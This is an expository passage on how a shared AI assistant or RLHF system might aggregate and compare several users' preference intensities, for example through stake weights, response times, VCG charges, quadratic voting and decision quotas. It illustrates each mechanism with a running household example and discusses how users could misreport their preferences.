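Guarantees of this kind may not hold for real systems. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence (2026)* traces the approach to a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about steering a list of payoffs towards a target set. The theorem assumes that the learner can always find an exact best response, but developers train neural networks with approximate estimates of reward. According to the paper, widely used RLHF systems don't work this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* lists MaxMin-RLHF among several methods that make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but describes some of this work as not yet settled practice.

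A developer can also use a concave objective to choose whom to ask for feedback. *Who Should We Listen to More? (2026)* measures how well the available feedback represents each type of user, then chooses new questions to maximise a welfare function of those measurements. The worst-off person under this method is the one whose preferences the feedback represents least well. This avoids comparing how satisfied people are with their lives, but it doesn't settle whose interests should win when the model has learned them all. The paper contrasts its approach with that of Zhong and colleagues (2024), who learned a separate reward function for each party and trained a single model on Nash, utilitarian and maximin objectives.

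Such objectives are particularly difficult for methods that learn rewards from comparisons. In the Boltzmann model, choices depend only on differences in utility, so no number of comparisons reveals anyone's level. The developer has to set each person's zero by convention, and under maximin that convention can decide the outcome. In the original table, the lowest utility is 0 under plan A, 0 under B and 6 under C, so C wins. If the assistant's estimates for Ben are all 10 points too high, they predict his choices just as well as accurate ones would. But the lowest estimate under plan A is now Chloe's 7, which is higher than Ana's 6 under plan C, so the assistant picks A as the best plan for the worst off, even though it is Ben's worst plan.

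## Measuring intensity by what users give up

Caps, common scales and concave transforms all adjust the numbers after users have supplied them. The assistant could instead arrange for users to lose something by supplying false numbers, which would make their claims informative. So far, Ana has been able to triple her reported utilities without giving anything up.

Asking users to give something up separates those who care a lot from those who care a little only if the first group would give it up and the second wouldn't. Suppose users must queue for an hour before they can call a plan urgent. If everyone would wait, everyone loses an hour and the assistant still can't tell who cares more.

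### What trade-offs and gambles reveal

Suppose Ana would do up to two hours of extra chores to get plan A instead of C, and up to three hours to get C instead of B. If each hour lowers her utility by 2 points, these offers match her utility differences of 4 and 6. If the assistant holds her to her offers, exaggerating means doing more chores than the plan is worth to her.

Gambles can also measure intensity this way. Suppose the assistant can arrange private versions of the three plans that affect only Ana. It asks her how high the chance of A must be for her to prefer a gamble between A and B to getting C for certain. It then draws a chance at random between 0% and 100%. If the draw is above her answer, she gets the gamble with that chance of A. Otherwise, she gets C. Her best answer is her true threshold, 60%.

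Under range normalisation, Ana could get plan A for the group by rating C below 1. To support that rating in the private test, she has to answer just under 10%. Whenever the draw falls between 10% and 60%, she gets a gamble she likes less than C, so she loses an average of 1.25 points across all draws. If the lie also changes the group's plan, she gains 4 points, so lying still benefits her unless the private test matters to her more than 3.2 times as much as the group's plan.

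Ana's offers to do chores don't determine the scale of her utilities, and neither do her answers about gambles, as explained earlier. If all her utilities were ten times as large, plan A would be worth ten times as much to her, but so would an hour free of chores, so she would still offer two hours.

Suppose Ben would do three hours of chores to keep plan C instead of A, which is more than Ana offers. This shows that he cares more only if an hour of chores is an equal sacrifice for both of them, and it may not be if Ana has two jobs and Ben is retired. Similarly, the willingness of Scanlon's monument builder to go hungry shows how he ranks the monument against food, but not how much either matters to him compared with other people's concerns. To compare people by their sacrifices, the assistant needs a yardstick, something it assumes is equally hard for everyone to give up.

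### Living with the demonstration

When people demonstrate a task in the real world, they often have to live with the result. Someone who digs up the lawn to convince a robot that they love gardening no longer has a lawn. Fickinger and colleagues call a system "collegial" if users get enough of their reward from their own demonstrations to make honesty worthwhile. In their model, each user chooses the demonstration that maximises

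s × (reward from the demonstration itself) + (reward from what the robot does afterwards)

They write the weight s as β, but it has nothing to do with the rationality parameter, so we call it the stake weight.

In the earlier household example, Ana wanted the robot to spend 30 minutes a day in the garden. She demonstrated 40, the most she could, to pull the average towards her. Suppose her own gardening now matters to her too, and that any departure from 30 minutes, whether hers or the robot's, costs her the square of the difference. If Ben still demonstrates 10 minutes, her best demonstration is (50 + 120s) ÷ (1 + 4s) minutes, up to the limit of 40:

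| Stake weight s | Ana gardens for | The robot gardens for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 0.25 | 40 | 25 |
| 1 | 34 | 22 |
| 10 | 30.5 | 20.2 |

Her exaggeration shrinks quickly but never quite disappears, because the last few seconds of it cost her almost nothing.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that users have no reason to mislead the robot if every lie loses them at least some fixed amount of reward and the stake weight s is high enough. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, s > M is enough. A demonstration that falls short of the user's best then loses at least one point, which counts as s points, while the robot's next action can't be worth more than M. If rewards aren't whole numbers, the condition is s > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap in reward between any user's best action and a worse one.

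Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each tried out a plan privately before the assistant chose one for the group. M would be 10 and γ would be 3, the gap between Chloe's two favourite plans, so a stake weight above 3.3 would keep everyone honest. This assumes the assistant takes a single action. If it takes many and their rewards add up, users have more to gain by misleading it, so the stake weight must be correspondingly higher.

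A lower stake weight still reduces the incentive to vote tactically. Fickinger and colleagues consider an election with three voters and three options, in which each voter's utilities add up to 1 and a random draw settles ties. A third of all possible utility functions give a voter a reason to vote tactically in some situation when s = 0, compared with a ninth when s = 1.

Suppose a voter has utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people vote for her second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, which is worth 0.33 to her, while a vote for her second choice secures 0.4, so at s = 0 she abandons her favourite. At s = 1, she also receives the reward from whatever she votes for, so she would lose 0.1 and gain only 0.07 by switching. The same calculation for other values of s gives a manipulable share of 1/(3(2s + 1)), which is below 2% at s = 10.

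In a simulated grid, Fickinger and colleagues found that a strategic user had an incentive to be honest once the stake weight exceeded about 100. That number isn't directly comparable with the guarantee, because the simulated user balanced their own reward against a squared distance between feature totals. But a threshold of 100 is very demanding if it is even roughly typical. People build robots to save themselves work, so a useful robot acts far more often than its users demonstrate. If a user spends one day on demonstrations and the robot then works for a year, the stake weight is about 1/365.

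In an earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues express the requirement as a number of demonstrations. If the robot will act only once after the demonstrations, it would have to watch Chloe choose 34 times to rule out strategies in which she misleads it more than 10% of the time.

Honest demonstrations still reveal only each user's favourite. To learn more, Fickinger and colleagues have people take turns operating the robot mentioned earlier. It carries out a user's choice only if that user hasn't chosen it before, so each user works down their own ranking. An option gets 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place and 1/3 for each third place. Half the time, the robot stops early and picks an option completely at random. Otherwise, it draws one with probability proportional to its points.

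With honest rankings, plan A gets 1.83 points, B gets 1.67 and C gets 2. The robot chooses C about 35% of the time, and the expected true total is 16.5, compared with 16.3 for a completely random choice. The method protects against very bad outcomes in the worst case, but it makes little use of the fact that C is a good compromise.

Even a very high stake weight doesn't show how much anyone cares. If Ana's utilities were ten times as large, both her losses and her gains from misleading the robot would be ten times as large. A collegial system therefore discourages her from lying about what she wants, but it can't detect whether she is a utility monster.

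Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would not have learned to make racist remarks if it had read people's work accounts instead of anonymous ones, since sending offensive messages from a work account has consequences. Users who lie in that setting risk their reputations. But a system that relies on reputation may also discourage honest users from expressing wishes that are unpopular or private.

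### Response times

People usually take longer over a close decision than an easy one. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, give an example from earlier data in which people chose between the same gambles twice. The median time was 1.4 seconds for choices they later repeated and 2.4 seconds for choices they later reversed.

The drift-diffusion model explains this pattern. In it, a person choosing between two options gathers noisy evidence until the balance of evidence reaches b in favour of either one. On average, the balance moves towards the better option at a rate v, the utility difference between the two. The threshold b measures the person's caution. A more cautious person takes longer and makes fewer mistakes.

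If we ignore response times, this is the Boltzmann choice model with β = 2b. Ana's careful deliberation, which made her look more intense than she was, is a high b. Response times help to separate her caution from her intensity. If a choice of plan A counts as +1 and a choice of C as −1, then

½ × ln(odds of picking A) = b × v

(average choice) ÷ (average decision time) = v ÷ b

Multiplying the two lines gives v², so the assistant can work out both v and b. Earlier, three different people could have picked A over C 90% of the time. The model predicts very different response times for them:

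| Caution b | True gap v | Picks A over C | Relative decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 8.8 | 90% | 1 |
| 0.27 | 4 | 90% | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 90% | 19 |

The assistant needs both lines. It overestimated Ana's gap by a factor of 2.2 when it used only her choices. If it used only the second line and assumed everyone had the typical caution of 0.125, it would underestimate her gap by the same factor, because she is slow as well as consistent.

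*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the second line to find one person's favourite option. The method can ignore caution because dividing all of a person's utilities by the same number doesn't change which option is best. In simulations based on three datasets of real people's choices and response times, it identified the best option more reliably than methods using choices alone. An estimator based on both lines did not perform as consistently well in the same tests. That is discouraging for a shared assistant, which can't ignore differences in caution between users.

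Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. Someone shopping online may skip almost every product, so it is hard to tell from their choices which ones they dislike most, but they will tend to skip those fastest. In the model, if a person picks the better of two options 98% of the time, the information in their choices falls to about 7% of its maximum. The information in choices and response times together falls to about 48% of its maximum. Times also help with users who always choose the same option. Their average choice divided by their average time is finite, so the estimated gap between the options is finite too, as long as the assistant knows how cautious they are.

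Response times can also reduce the need for assumptions about noise in choices. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show that if the distributions of response times meet a simple condition, choices reveal which option a person prefers, whatever form the noise takes. This partly answers Skalse and colleagues' worry about relying on the Boltzmann model, but knowing which option each person prefers isn't enough to compare how strong their preferences are.

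### Whose seconds count the same?

Comparing people with the drift-diffusion model requires assuming that evidence is equally noisy in everyone's mind and that the assistant can separate the time people spend deciding from the time they spend reading the question. Suppose Ben takes twice as long as he otherwise would because he is using a second language. If the assistant treats all of this time as deliberation, it divides his estimated intensity by √2, or about 1.4. If reasons like this made Ben and Chloe each a little over five times slower than Ana, Ana would reach her capture threshold without exaggerating.

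Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, rank response times separately for each person, so they never compare one person's times with another's. They then look for utilities that differ more between options when the person chose faster. In tests with simulated response times, in which some groups were slower than others, their method matched the standard one with 61–83% of the data. Their tests on language used agreement between annotators instead of response times.

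This makes the method robust to slow readers, but it can't provide a common scale. As Kaufmann and colleagues note, rankings of differences determine a utility function only up to a linear transformation, so each person's unit is still arbitrary.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* does compare people's response times directly, by assuming that everybody has the same unknown level of caution. Its method can then estimate the population's average utilities even if each person is anonymous and answers only one question. With unlimited data, it would avoid the distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved unavoidable for methods that use only choices. In the example with 100 people, 30 of whom strongly objected to a new option, the method could give their objections full weight because they would answer quickly.

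The paper tests the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 means that the estimated preferences point in exactly the right direction, the method scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993–0.994 for choices alone. But this score depends only on the relative importance of money and delay, not on the size of the utilities. The preferences treated as correct were an average of utilities estimated from each person's choices, so a very consistent person would have counted as a very intense one. The experiment therefore supports using response times to learn what a population wants, but doesn't show that they put individuals on a common scale.

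*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also reports better results from combining response times with choices than from using choices alone, in experiments on people's preferences between images. Its method is designed so that small errors in predicting response times don't bias the rewards it learns. This protects against a poor model of response times, but not against users who deliberately answer faster or slower.

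### When users know that speed matters

Konovalov and Krajbich studied people who had a reason to hide how much they cared. In two experiments, with 90 and 66 participants, a seller named a price and a buyer accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, the seller could make one more offer. At a price of 40, buyers who valued the item at 50 rejected the offer faster on average than buyers who valued it at 60. Sellers who knew how long a rejection had taken offered smaller price cuts after slow rejections.

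When buyers knew that sellers could see their response times, they rejected offers faster. Their times still reflected how much they were giving up, but less strongly. Some participants paid little attention to speed. When sellers could see the times from the beginning, Konovalov and Krajbich found little evidence that either side used them strategically. In a separate survey, nearly half of respondents said they paid attention to response times when they bargained.

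Speed is more informative than talk because people who hurry make more mistakes. A buyer who rejects an offer too quickly may turn down a good deal. But this risk protects a seller better than it would protect a shared assistant. The buyers had to judge a new price in each round, whereas Ana already knows that she wants plan A, so she can answer immediately with no risk of a mistake.

If the assistant uses both lines of the model, Ana triples her apparent gap by making the same choices nine times as fast. She needs to answer only a little over five times as fast to reach her capture threshold, and she could write a program to click for her.

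### Paying for influence

Money is a more familiar measure of intensity. Under the pivotal charge, also called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charge, each user pays an amount equal to the loss their report causes everyone else. Fickinger and colleagues explain in their earlier paper that this makes users bear the harm their strategic behaviour does to others.

Suppose that a dollar is worth one point of utility to Ana, Ben and Chloe alike. If they are honest, the assistant picks plan C. To calculate each charge, it asks what the other two could have had if this user had not taken part:

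| User | Best total for the others without this user | Total for the others under C | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 (plan C) | 16 | $0 |
| Ben | 17 (plan A) | 16 | $1 |
| Chloe | 12 (plan C) | 12 | $0 |

Ben pays $1 because the assistant would have picked A without him. If Ana exaggerates enough to get A, the others receive 7 instead of 16, so she pays $9. Plan A is worth 10 to her, so she nets 1, compared with 6 if she had been honest.

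Honesty is best for her whatever the others report. If u is her true utility and r is the others' reported total, her net gain from plan x is

u(x) + r(x) − (the others' best total without her)

She can't affect the last term, so the best plan for her is the one with the largest u + r. The assistant picks that plan if she reports u truthfully. The impossibility theorems described earlier don't rule this out, because they concern rules that must work for all possible preferences. Here everyone prefers more money to less, and an extra dollar is worth the same to a person whichever plan the group gets.

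Unlike range normalisation, the charge lets real intensity affect the choice. If Ana's utilities really are three times as large, the assistant picks A and charges her $9. Her net gain is 30 − 9 = 21, compared with 18 from plan C, so she is better off paying.

### Money also measures wealth

The amount a person will pay is their gain in utility divided by what a dollar is worth to them, and a dollar is usually worth less to someone rich. The calculation instead treated a dollar as worth the same to everyone. Fickinger and colleagues make this objection to voting systems in which people pay to express how strongly they care.

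Suppose Ana is rich and a dollar is worth only a fifth of a point to her. Her wealth gives her a scale factor of 5, so her gain of 4 points from plan A is worth $20. Ben and Chloe would together pay only $9 to avoid plan A, so the assistant picks it. Ana pays $9, which lowers her utility by 1.8 points. Nobody has lied, but the group has a plan with a true total of 17 instead of 22.

If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, as it is when utility is the logarithm of wealth, Ana reaches her capture threshold when she is only 2.25 times as rich as the others.

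Willingness to pay can also understate real intensity. Suppose instead that Ana is poor and in severe pain, so that plan A is worth 40 points more to her than C. If a dollar is worth 5 points to her, she will pay no more than $8 for A. The assistant picks C because the others would lose $9 under A, even though Ana loses more than four times as much utility under C as they would under A.

A designer could adjust the charges for wealth, but would need to know how much less a dollar is worth to a richer person. That is another interpersonal comparison, and the adjustment would give users a reason to look poor. Having users give up hours instead of dollars would have a similar problem, because an hour is also worth more to some people than to others.

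Users can avoid the charge entirely by opening extra accounts. Suppose Ana opens a second account and claims on both that plan A is worth 1,000 to her and the other plans nothing. When the assistant calculates the charge for either account, it finds that A would have won without that account because of the other's claim, so it charges neither. Two real users who both want A can coordinate in the same way, so checking identities wouldn't completely solve the problem.

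The assistant also has to decide what to do with the money. It can't simply pass Ana's $9 to Ben and Chloe, because they would then gain by changing their reports to increase what she owes. Keeping the reports honest may require some of the users' money to leave the group.

### Equal budgets

One response to unequal wealth is to give everyone the same number of artificial credits, which they can spend only on influencing the assistant. Under quadratic voting, casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits. With 100 credits, a user can cast 10 votes on one issue or 5 votes on each of four issues.

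The squares give users a reason to spread their votes in proportion to how much they care about each issue. If every vote took the same number of credits, a user would do best to put them all on whichever issue mattered most. With squaring, the first vote on an issue takes 1 credit, the second takes 3 more and the third another 5, so it becomes worthwhile to spend credits on other issues too. If an extra vote is equally likely to change the result on every issue, the best number of votes on each is proportional to the user's stake in it.

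Suppose the assistant faces four yes-or-no decisions. A positive stake means that a user wants a yes:

| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Decision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's stakes | +4 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| Ana's votes | +8 | +4 | +4 | +2 |
| Ben's and Chloe's stakes, each | −1 | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| Ben's and Chloe's votes, each | −2 | +4 | +8 | +4 |

In a majority vote, Ana would lose the first decision by two to one. Under quadratic voting, she wins it by 8 votes to 4. This is the better result because she gains 4 points and the others lose 2 in total.

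But if Ana's stakes were all ten times as large, she would cast the same votes. The squares of a user's votes always add up to 100, much as equal variance gives everyone's utilities the same spread. Spending credits makes users rank their own concerns, but their total influence is equal because the designer gave them equal budgets.

### Saving credits and splitting accounts

Users can gain by spending their credits strategically. In the example, all three want a yes on decisions 2, 3 and 4, so Ben can safely stop voting on them and put all 100 credits into the first decision. His 10 votes and Chloe's 2 then beat Ana's 8. Ana can raise her votes to 10, but she still loses by 12 to 10. If Chloe does the same as Ben, the result is 20 votes to 10, the same outcome as a majority vote.

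Because each additional vote takes more credits than the last, users can also gain votes by splitting their credits between accounts. One account with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on an issue, but four accounts with 25 credits each can cast 20 in total. Even if the assistant checks identities, Ana could give half her 100 credits to a friend who has no stake in the decision, and together they could cast about 14 votes for her side.

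The wealth problem returns if people pay for their votes with real money, as in the version studied by the mathematician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl. In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives instead used quadratic voting with 100 artificial credits each to help set their spending priorities. Their vote shows that people can use such a system, but not that it measured intensity correctly, since nobody had an independent measure to compare the votes with.

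Storable votes are a simpler kind of budget. Each person receives one vote per decision and can save votes to cast several on a later decision. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) tested the idea in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*. Participants cast more votes when they had more at stake, and their total payoffs came close to what the theory predicted, though they didn't follow the theoretically best strategies. However, the experimenters assigned the stakes in money, so they had a common unit that a shared assistant lacks.

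### Quotas across many decisions

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) analyses a budget of claims. Suppose an assistant makes 100 separate decisions, already knows that each has a 20% chance of being urgent for Ana, and lets her describe exactly 20 as urgent. She can then exaggerate a minor concern only by playing down an urgent one.

A quota can force honest users to misreport. If Ana happens to have 24 urgent concerns among the 100 decisions, she has to describe four of them as minor. Her number of urgent concerns typically varies by about 4, which is 4% of the decisions. With 10,000 decisions it varies by about 40, or 0.4%. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of linked decisions grows, the loss from users' incentives to lie becomes negligible.

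A household that made one shared decision a week would need almost two years to make 100. The proof also assumes that the decisions are independent copies of the same problem, but real concerns tend to arise together. If Ana falls ill, many decisions may become urgent for her at once, and she may already have used up her quota.

Most importantly, the assistant has to know in advance how often each user's concerns are urgent. If 60 of the 100 decisions really are urgent for Ana, she has to describe 40 of them as minor under a quota of 20. The assistant could give her a larger quota, but it would need evidence that her concerns are urgent more often. If it relied on her word, she could ask for a larger quota without giving anything up, and so could Ben and Chloe.
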